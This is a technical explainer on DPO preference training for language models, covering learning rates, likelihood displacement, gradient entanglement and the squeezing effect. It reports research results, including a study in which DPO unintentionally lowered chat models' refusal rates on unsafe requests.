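The loss for a pair starts at 0.693. By the time βΔ = 2, it has fallen to 0.127 and the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 88%, so most of the possible improvement has already happened. With β = 0.1, this takes a margin Δ of 20 nats. If the chosen response gains 10 nats and the rejected one loses 10, spread evenly over 500 tokens each, every token's log-probability changes by 0.02 nats. That would raise a token in the chosen response from a probability of 0.600 to 0.612.

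SFT often has to change the model more than preference training does, since it may have to teach a base model a new format and style. In an invented example, raising a typical token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 requires increasing its log-probability by 0.18 nats, nine times as much.

Kruzhilov's training logs make it possible to estimate how quickly Adam could cover 20 nats. In the LoRA run on Qwen3 4B, the norm of the gradient near the start was 8.9e-5 with β = 1e-6. Dividing by β/2 gives 178 for the gradient of the batch's average margin. Adam's first step moves each of the 33 million trainable parameters by about η in the direction that raises this margin. To a first approximation, the margin therefore rises by at most

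η · √33,000,000 · 178 ≈ η · 1,000,000

With η = 2e-5, a common SFT rate, the limit is 20 nats per step. With η = 5e-7, it is 0.5 nats, so a 20-nat change would take at least 40 steps.

Real steps fall short of this limit, which assumes that all parameters have equally large gradients. Warm-up also keeps the first steps short, and different batches push the parameters in different directions. The linear approximation becomes unreliable over such a long step, too. Still, the estimate suggests how an SFT-sized learning rate could move the model the whole distance within a few steps and then keep moving it further for the rest of the run. In SFT, a change of 20 nats over 500 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, a small part of the distance in the example above.

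Useful runs may stop well before βΔ = 2. Shiromani twice repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Ai2 model. That stage used length-normalized DPO with β = 5 and a peak learning rate of 2.5e-6. After 2,955 steps, the training margins were 0.54 and 0.65. If these figures include β, as they usually do in training logs, βΔ was only about a third of the way to 2 when the runs ended. Both runs closely reproduced the size of the weight change in the released model.

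As training continues, it depends on fewer and fewer pairs. Sasaki and Sato trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs and added up each pair's weight, σ(−βΔ), over the run. The top 10% of pairs accounted for 11% to 12% of the total after one epoch and 44% to 52% after three. By then most pairs contributed little, but each step still changed the whole model.

The required distance can't be the whole explanation. Reaching βΔ = 2 takes a gap of 0.4 nats per token in length-normalized DPO with β = 5, compared with only 0.04 in plain DPO with β = 0.1 and 500-token responses. The length-normalized version should therefore tolerate larger steps on long responses, but Tülu 3 8B was trained with the same learning rate, 5e-7, as the older recipes.

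*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested DPO on very short responses. The task was paraphrase detection, with the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect label as the rejected one. With β = 0.2, reaching βΔ = 2 requires a Δ of 10 nats, spread over the very few tokens in a label. The learning rate made little difference, although the lowest value in the sweep, 5e-6, did slightly better. This fits the idea that sensitivity comes partly from spreading a small required change over many tokens, but doesn't prove it, because classification differs from open-ended writing in many other ways.

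### A gap without a target

SFT can correct some overshoots. Suppose the training data continue a phrase with "blue" 80% of the time and "grey" 20%. If a large step raises the model's probability for "blue" to 95%, the average gradient in later batches pushes it back towards 80%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) analyses SFT and DPO in one framework, where the gap between a prediction and its target is one of three factors that determine the effect of an update.

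A preference pair doesn't set a target for either probability. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, make this visible by rewriting the loss as

loss = −log [x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)]

where x₁ is the chosen response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ is the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss is the same for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5 as for x₁ = 0.02 and x₂ = 0.005, although in the second case the chosen response is 50 times less likely than under the reference model.

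Feng and colleagues also differentiate this loss and find that the slope for x₁ is x₂/x₁ times the slope for x₂. Since x₂ becomes smaller than x₁ during training, they conclude that DPO lowers the rejected probability faster than it raises the chosen one. But those slopes are with respect to the ratios, and the gradient reaches the model's parameters through log-probabilities. Multiplying the first slope by x₁ and the second by x₂ converts them to slopes with respect to log-probabilities, which are equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the DPO gradient above. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why both probabilities often fall together, which the next section discusses.

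Long steps are riskier because a preference loss has no target. If a step lowers the log-probabilities of both responses by the same amount or makes the margin too large, the loss on that pair doesn't reverse the change. The loss also sets no lower limit on the rejected response's probability.

Supervised fine-tuning can correct an overshoot only in patterns that recur in the data, because the loss on a response that appears once keeps falling until the model gives that response a probability of 100%.

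### Changes in weights and predictions

In released models, SFT moves the weights much further than DPO. Shiromani measured relative distances of 0.15 to 0.16 for the two SFT stages of Olmo 3 7B, compared with 0.00088 for Instruct DPO and 0.00038 for Think DPO. For Tülu 3 8B, the distances were 0.026 for SFT and 0.00084 for DPO. *GRRR* (2026) gives 0.0003 for the DPO stage of a Qwen2.5 7B model.

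These distances show that a tiny change to the weights can be enough for DPO. The developers had already chosen low learning rates, so the distances don't show that a larger change would do harm. SFT runs can also be much longer. Mahadik and colleagues trained for about 30,000 SFT steps, while the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B took about 2,100.

DPO also tends to leave most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that it left 81.4% of the weights in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in the 70B version unchanged, ignoring differences of up to 0.00001. They found that SFT stages left only 6% to 15% unchanged, and suggest that preference data requires less change because it is closer to what the model already writes.

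Rounding accounts for much of this pattern. The released weights are in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, which rounds away many small changes. When Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with 32-bit weights, DPO changed nearly all of them. Some training scripts also keep only 16-bit weights during training. In that setting, a DPO run at 5e-7 left 99% of the weights unchanged and moved the weights about a fourteenth as far overall as the 32-bit run did. A learning rate that seems safe in a script with 16-bit weights may therefore be too high in one with 32-bit weights.

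The distance between weights is also an imperfect guide to behaviour, since some directions affect the output more than others. Shiromani's measurements of the 32-bit runs give a rough estimate of how far each method moved the model's next-token predictions on a mix of web pages, chats, mathematics and code. With both methods at a learning rate of 5e-7, the KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.006 nats per token for SFT and 0.005 for DPO. At 5e-6, it is about 0.028 for SFT and 0.076 for DPO.

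At the higher learning rate, DPO disturbed the model's predictions about 2.7 times as much as SFT. Interpolating between the two DPO runs suggests that cutting the learning rate by slightly more than half would have removed this difference. Many recipes cut it by a factor of 10 to 40, so the rest of the gap must have other causes. The most plausible are the short distance that DPO needs to cover and its weaker correction of overshoots.

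This estimate comes from one small model, with one run per setting, and both methods started from the base model instead of being run in sequence. None of the studies here measured KL divergence after SFT and then after DPO in a single pipeline, or compared gradient norms between the two stages, so the explanation still lacks a direct test.

Low learning rates are common for DPO but not universal, and some researchers have used rates that are normal for SFT. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) used plain DPO with β = 0.1 for two epochs on UltraFeedback. The learning rate was 5e-7 for Pythia 2.8B with a batch size of 32, but 1e-5 for Llama 3 8B with a batch size of 256 and 5e-5 for Qwen3 1.7B with a batch size of 512. The large batches help explain the high rates. The Qwen3 run took only about 240 steps, but its learning rate times the number of steps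 was still 0.012, over ten times the value for Tülu 3 8B.

Part of the gap may also come from SFT rates that are too high. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, call 2e-5 for SFT and 5e-7 for DPO the most common choices. They derive SFT from an objective that includes a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, and show that in the usual SFT loss this penalty becomes a constant and so contributes no gradient. Since nothing in the loss then keeps the model close to its starting point, they lowered the SFT learning rate to compensate. After the same kind of DPO stage, models trained with the lower SFT rate did better on instruction-following tests, and in the best case the win rate rose from 15.6% to 21.5%.

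## Why do the chosen and rejected probabilities both fall?

The DPO gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. In practice both log-probabilities often fall, and the margin grows only because the rejected one falls further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement" and defined it as occurring when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

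The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. Log-probabilities also have more room to fall than to rise, because they can't exceed zero. A one-word answer that already has a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats, so nearly all of a 20-nat margin has to come from the rejected response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that lowering the rejected response's probability can keep reducing the loss, whatever probability the chosen one has.

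The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. Whether this does harm depends on what those other responses are.

### The first explanations

In *Smaug* (February 2024), the earliest of the six reports that Razin and colleagues list, Pal and colleagues saw chosen log-probabilities fall when the two responses in a pair differed by only a few edits. Two months later, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the "negative gradient", their term for the part of an update that lowers a response's probability. DPO and PPO have one, but SFT does not. In their experiments, methods with a negative gradient generally beat methods that only raise probabilities, so lowering probabilities is part of what makes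 DPO useful. They attributed the joint fall to similar responses, large numbers of training pairs and limited model capacity.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argued that some fall is to be expected after SFT. Suppose that SFT used the chosen responses as its examples and matched their distribution well. The chosen responses are then typical outputs of the reference model π₀, and their average change in log-probability is approximately

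E[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] = −KL(π₀ ‖ π)

with the average over responses from π₀. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average can only stay the same or fall. For instance, if the reference model gives two answers 50% each and training shifts them to 80% and 20%, one gains 0.47 nats and the other loses 0.92, for an average of −0.22.

The equation behind this argument applies only if the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own output, and in many recipes they come from a stronger model. It also describes newly sampled responses, whereas training can raise the probability of the particular responses in the dataset. When Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues skipped SFT, the chosen responses stayed more likely under the trained model than under the reference model. *MaPPO* (2025) therefore overstates the argument when it summarizes it as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the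 likelihood of the chosen response.

If the reference model wrote both responses, the equation applies to the pair. The chosen response's log-probability can then rise, but on fresh samples the rejected response's log-probability must fall by at least as much on average.

### How one step lowers both

A more general explanation comes from Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the chosen log-probability and g⁻ for the gradient of the rejected one. One step of SGD on the pair moves the parameters by C · (g⁺ − g⁻), where C = ηβσ(−βΔ) is a positive number. For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the step (multiply matching entries and add up the results):

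change in chosen ≈ C · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

change in rejected ≈ C · (g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

Each response's change depends on the gradient of the other, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Subtracting the two lines shows that the margin grows by C · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. The two responses can still move in three different ways:

| Inner product g⁺ · g⁻ | Chosen | Rejected |
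| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than both ‖g⁺‖² and ‖g⁻‖² | Rises | Falls |
| More than ‖g⁺‖² but less than ‖g⁻‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| More than ‖g⁻‖² but less than ‖g⁺‖² | Rises further | Rises |

The inner product can't exceed both squared norms, because it is at most the product of the two norms.

Suppose the chosen gradient has norm 1, the rejected gradient has norm 2, their inner product is 1.5, and C is 1. The chosen log-probability then changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected one by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. Both fall, but the margin grows by 2, so the loss decreases as intended.

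The inner product is the two norms multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so both log-probabilities fall when the cosine exceeds ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖. In the example, the cosine is 0.75 and the ratio is 0.5. Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, both can fall only if the rejected gradient has the larger norm, however similar the gradients' directions are.

Yuan and colleagues report that it often is. Length is one likely reason, since the gradient of a longer response sums over more tokens. Another is that unlikely tokens tend to have larger gradients, so the rejected gradient may grow as training makes that response less likely. This would fit the results in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), where the chosen log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one fell throughout.

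The derivation assumes SGD. Adam rescales the step for each parameter, so, ignoring Adam's averaging over past batches, the same conditions hold only if the inner product gives more weight to parameters whose gradients are typically small. The fall in both probabilities doesn't depend on using SGD. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose and fell together from step to step and declined overall.

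### Why shared words matter

The gradients of two responses align most where the responses contain the same words. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment". The model gives the word "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". For simplicity, assume there is only one alternative to "sentiment".

A model computes a score for each word, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. For the two words, the gradient of the log-probability of "sentiment" with respect to the logits is (0.1, −0.1) in the chosen response and (0.2, −0.2) in the rejected one. The rejected gradient is larger because the model gave "sentiment" a lower probability there, although the word is equally correct in both responses. DPO subtracts the rejected gradient from the chosen one and steps in the direction (−0.1, 0.1), which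 lowers the score of "sentiment". If the change carries over fully between the two contexts, the word's log-probability falls by 0.02 · C nats in the chosen response and 0.04 · C nats in the rejected one.

Yuan and colleagues prove a general result for two responses that differ in a single word. To a first approximation, words before the difference keep their probability, the differing word in the chosen response gains probability, and the shared words after it lose probability. The result assumes that the model assigns those later words a higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one. The longer the shared ending, the more probability it loses in total.

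They tested this on GPT-2 small with short statements from tweets. The chosen response gave the correct sentiment and the rejected response gave the opposite. With one-word answers, the chosen log-probability rose. It fell when both answers ended in "sentiment", and fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, while for some of the shared words the cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients was close to 1.

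### One prompt and one token

Shared endings can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also found the effect in single-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one word whether it would say such a thing. After one epoch of SFT on 1,000 of these prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-7. They did ten runs per word pair, each with a randomly chosen prompt, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step.

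They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Benign gains | Catastrophic gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
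| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variant of "No" | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

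The most dramatic change in the table, the drop in the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama 3 8B, was harmless because almost all of that probability went to lower-case "yes", with or without a leading space. The catastrophic gains occurred when the chosen and rejected words were close in meaning, such as "No" and "Never".

Even those gains were often brief. In OLMo 1B, training to prefer "No" over "Never" had raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 0.40 after five steps. By step 25, that gain had not lasted, and lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. In four of the six rows, the chosen word ended the 100 steps more likely than it began, by between 0.18 and 0.86. It had either risen far above its starting value and then fallen partway back, or dipped and then recovered. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so those four cases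 would not count as displacement over the whole run.

The experiments still show that several possible causes aren't necessary. There was only one training pair, so the effect doesn't require a large dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model surely has the capacity to learn one word. Razin and colleagues also repeated the runs on base models without SFT, and in Llama 3 8B the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to below 0.01. Displacement can therefore occur without SFT on the chosen responses, though SFT may contribute to it.

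In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost it, as intended. Many of the chosen responses lost probability only when there were many pairs, which they attribute to links in meaning between responses. Despite the apparent disagreement, this is compatible with Razin and colleagues' results, because in most of their runs the chosen word also gained probability during the first five steps. Razin and colleagues agree that extra pairs can make displacement worse, most obviously when the chosen response to one prompt is the rejected response to another.

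### How "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

Razin and colleagues explain the single-token results by looking at how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector W_z, called its unembedding, and its logit is the inner product W_z · h. Training on a pair of single tokens moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected one's, so the logit of any other token changes according to how well its unembedding aligns with that direction.

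An invented vocabulary of three words shows what can happen. Let "No" have the vector (2, 2), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 2). One could read the first coordinate as negativity and the second as plainness. The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−1, 3), which means plainer but also less negative, and "Yes" lies further that way than "No" does. The changes below are per unit of step size, for a very small step:

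| Word | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 0.5 | +4 | −0.6 |
| Never | 0.1 | −6 | −10.6 |
| Yes | 0.4 | +8 | +3.4 |

The change in a word's log-probability is the change in its logit minus the average logit change over all words, weighted by their probabilities. Here that average is 4.6. The logit of "No" rises by less, so "No" becomes less likely. Training also adjusts the words' own vectors, which pushes "No" back up, but only by about 0.2 with these numbers.

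The update to the words' vectors (the unembeddings) always favours the chosen word. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding h stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, the probability of a single chosen token can't fall. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a model in which training changes only the last layer. Displacement in one-word answers therefore comes from changes in h, and a theory that treats h as fixed can't explain it. The squeezing effect, which the next section covers, comes from an analysis that treats h as fixed.

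### Which pairs cause the fall

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues show that the hidden embeddings at every token matter as well. They condensed the result into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen response and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one, then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A high score means that the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses are similar. The formula has the same shape as the entanglement condition, in which the chosen log-probability falls when g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖² is positive, but it uses hidden embeddings in place of gradients. This takes much less compute, because one pass through the dataset yields every score. In the exact formula, each pair of tokens has its own coefficient, and on average only a little over 69% of these coefficients are positive. CHES simplifies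 the formula by setting them all to one.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and took subsets of 512 pairs from across the range of scores. They then trained a separate model on each subset for one epoch (16 steps). The chosen responses lost more probability on higher-scoring subsets, without exception on UltraFeedback, and gained probability on the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict the fall.

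The score also partly measures response length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to H⁺ · H⁻. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. One of the lowest-scoring pairs had a chosen recipe of 508 tokens and a rejected response of 16 tokens with no recipe. The effect of length may be more than an artefact, because both probabilities can fall together only if the rejected response has a large gradient, and long rejected responses tend to have one.

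Later work has mostly continued to link displacement to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that, for both chosen and rejected responses, those most likely after SFT became much less likely after DPO, and traced this to near-identical pairs in common datasets. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called displacement a critical issue for direct alignment and linked it to similar pairs.

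### From refusing to complying

In the best-known experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. A judge model marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another.

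After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Llama had refused twice before training to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

The learning rate was 5e-6, ten times that of Zephyr and Tülu 2. Razin and colleagues tried five rates up to 1e-5 and picked the largest that still lowered the loss. With about 370 training prompts and a batch size of 32, an epoch lasted only about 12 steps. The drop to 33.4% therefore reflects displacement at the highest workable rate they tried, and it might have been much smaller at 5e-7.

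"Unintentional Unalignment" compares three ways to prevent the drop. The first keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The second adds an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the chosen log-probability. The third replaces the data with pairs from several other models, in which people had labelled one response as a refusal and the other as compliance.

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
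| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Falls sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rises more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

The log-probabilities are average changes in nats. The SFT term made the chosen log-probabilities rise instead of fall, but filtering improved refusals more, even though the chosen responses still lost 28 to 46 nats. By the definition above, likelihood displacement still occurred in the filtered runs, but it was benign. The chosen log-probability is therefore an unreliable indicator of harm, and anyone who sees it fall in a training log has to read some of the model's responses to tell whether the fall is harmful.

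The filtered run may have had less training than the others, which weakens the comparison. Five per cent of 370 pairs is fewer than 20, which fits into a single batch, so if the run lasted one epoch like the others, it took one step instead of 12. Less training could explain a smaller drop in refusals, though not an increase. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

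Discarding at least 85% of a dataset also leaves far less data to train on, and it may waste useful information. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against throwing out pairs that are difficult or cause displacement, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* suggests that such pairs may still be useful when used in something other than a margin loss. A later section compares these remedies.

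### When a fall is part of the optimum

Even in theory, the chosen response should sometimes lose probability. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the log-probability of a response changes by r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). A response therefore loses probability if its reward is too low compared with the rewards of other responses the model could write, even if it was the chosen one in its pair.

Suppose that the reference model writes excellent answers 10% of the time, decent ones 45% of the time and poor ones 45% of the time, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal changes are:

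| Answer | Share before | Reward | Change in log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | 10% | 2 | +2.3 |
| Decent | 45% | 1 | −7.7 |
| Poor | 45% | 0 | −17.7 |

If a pair contains a decent answer and a poor one, both should become much less likely, because the optimal model almost always writes excellent answers.

But that pair alone doesn't show DPO that excellent answers exist. Kim and colleagues prove that if a model minimizes the DPO loss, so does any other model that scales down the probabilities of all the dataset's responses to a prompt by the same factor and spreads the freed probability over other responses in any way. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of decent and poor answers, while how the network generalizes determines whether the remaining probability goes to excellent answers or to nonsense.

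A fall in the chosen response's probability is harder to justify when that response is already close to ideal. Yuan and colleagues give the examples of data in which a much stronger model wrote the chosen responses, and mathematics or programming tasks with human solutions. Razin and colleagues add that in mathematics only a few responses are correct, so nearly any displacement is catastrophic. They cite four papers in which DPO tended to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning. This may be one reason SmolLM3 and the Olmo 3 Think models needed such low learning rates for long reasoning, though neither team tested it.

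DPO has a better record in general chat. It improved Zephyr, Tülu 2 and other models, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in that setting. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to take both probabilities to zero. This is a fair warning about training indefinitely, but real runs stop long before the probabilities reach zero.

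### What a smaller learning rate changes

The learning rate appears in the entanglement formulas only inside C, which multiplies the changes in both log-probabilities. Halving the learning rate halves each fall but can't turn it into a rise. Razin and colleagues derive their results for gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small. Displacement occurs there too, so it is not a side effect of overshooting. In their experiments with single tokens and CHES subsets, learning rates of 5e-8 and 5e-7 gave much the same results as 1e-7.

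In the example with gradient norms of 1 and 2, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 0.5 nats each time the margin grows by 2 nats. If the gradients kept those proportions, it would fall by 5 nats by the time the margin reached 20, whether training took 40 steps or 4,000. A lower learning rate helps mainly because a run with a fixed number of steps then ends at a smaller margin. Like stopping early, this limits displacement but gives up some of the preference learning.

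Getting the same margin with a smaller fall in probability requires either choosing pairs whose gradients overlap less or giving the chosen response more weight in the loss. Large steps also cause further damage, because these formulas hold only while each step is small.

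## Why do large steps make a run collapse?

A preference run collapses when the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall sharply and the model's accuracy falls with them. Ordinary likelihood displacement is less severe and can last a whole run while the model improves. The most likely cause of collapse is the part of the loss that pushes the rejected response down. That push doesn't weaken as the response becomes less likely, and a high learning rate lets it move the model far before the run ends.

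### Raising slows down, lowering doesn't

The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient is 0.5. If training raises the probability to 0.99, the gradient shrinks to 0.01, and further steps change little. If training lowers the probability to 0.01, the gradient grows to 0.99 and stays close to 1 however unlikely the token becomes.

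SFT only raises log-probabilities, so its gradient shrinks as the model learns each example. But once a rejected response's tokens are unlikely, each further step of the same size still lowers their log-probabilities by about as many nats as the step before.

DPO scales each pair's gradient by σ(−βΔ), which shrinks as the margin Δ grows. This limits the updates, but when β is small the factor shrinks slowly. With β = 0.1, a rejected response can lose 10 nats, which makes it 22,000 times less likely, while the factor falls only from 0.5 to 0.27. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that read images as well as text, the factor often reduces the gradient too little for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected response's share of the gradient stays large and noisy.

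### Where the probability goes

Pushing down an unlikely token also changes the probabilities of all the others. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The second is a good continuation, and the fourth is the next token of the rejected response. A gradient step of size s against the rejected token alone lowers its logit by 0.99 · s and raises the logit of each other token by s times that other token's probability.

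| Token | Probability before | Change in logit, s = 2 | Probability after, s = 2 | Probability after, s = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely | 0.70 | +1.40 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Good continuation | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.18 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −1.98 | 0.0004 | 0.007 |

With a step of 2, the probability of the most likely token rises by 0.17. The rejected token had a probability of only 0.01, so nearly all of this increase comes from the good continuation and the third token. The good continuation loses more than half of its probability even though its logit rises, because the logit of the most likely token rises by one unit more. With a step of 0.2, the probability of the good continuation falls only to 0.19.

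Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They analyse a simple classifier in which training changes only the last layer. They prove that a single step against one token lowers that token's probability and raises that of the most likely other token. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the starting distribution. If all tokens start out equally likely, all except the rejected one gain equally. If one token dominates, all the others tend to lose probability, and they lose more when the rejected token was already very unlikely.

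Pushing down a likely token instead raises the probability of the others. In the example, a step of 2 against the 0.70 token lowers it to 0.48 and raises the others to 0.37, 0.13 and 0.013, so the good continuation becomes nearly twice as likely. This is why Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing from on-policy data, where the rejected responses come from the model being trained. Responses from other models or from people are more likely to contain tokens that are improbable under that model.

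Ren and Sutherland add that a larger learning rate amplifies all these changes, because probabilities depend exponentially on logits. This is true of a single step, but small steps add up. Ten steps of 0.2, with a fresh gradient each time, take the four tokens to 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.0004, slightly more squeezing than one step of 2 causes. A low learning rate therefore helps mainly by limiting the total distance moved, as it does with likelihood displacement.

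A logit step of 2 is also far larger than most tokens get in practice. By the earlier estimate for a LoRA run on Qwen3 4B, a learning rate of 2e-5 can widen the margin by at most about 20 nats per step, which averages 0.02 nats per token over two responses of 500 tokens each. Some tokens move much more than that, but in real runs most of the squeezing must build up over many steps.

### Where the two pushes cancel

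The example leaves out the chosen response. At the first token where the two responses differ, both have the same context, so the chosen and rejected tokens compete in the same distribution. Raising the chosen token's probability also lowers every logit in proportion to its token's probability, and lowering the rejected token's probability raises every logit by the same amounts. These changes cancel, so the chosen token's logit rises by s and the rejected token's logit falls by s. If the good continuation is the chosen token, a step of 2 gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.65, 0.04 and 0.0006. The good continuation's probability more than triples, and there is no squeezing.

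Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, each later token in the rejected response follows a context that no chosen token shares. In that context, training only lowers the rejected token's probability, with no chosen token to raise. If two long responses diverge early, this is true of nearly every position in the rejected one.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation, crediting Razin and colleagues, but leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work. Their analysis can't show how squeezing in one context spreads to others, because it holds the hidden embeddings fixed. In principle, a model's output distribution could become very peaked after a rejected opening while the model still writes well after a good one. The damage to other responses depends on how much of the change in one context the network carries over to others.

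### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. During DPO, all of these eventually became less likely.

Ren and Sutherland found the missing probability in the model's most likely tokens. At each position in the chosen response, they recorded the log-probability of the most likely token. The sum over positions rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight epochs of DPO. SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself by less, from −130 to −90 nats. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the rise in these tokens' probability may explain why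 some DPO-trained models repeat phrases.

Squeezing predicts that the favourite tokens will gain probability, but this would also happen in any model that becomes more confident for other reasons. Comparing training stages gives more specific evidence. In runs of SFT followed by DPO, both at a learning rate of 5e-7, most of the tracked responses lost probability much faster once DPO began. The losses were faster still when SFT had lasted ten epochs rather than one. Longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, and in theory both strengthen squeezing. Since 5e-7 is an ordinary learning rate for DPO, the effect doesn't require large steps, although these runs lasted many more epochs than most recipes use.

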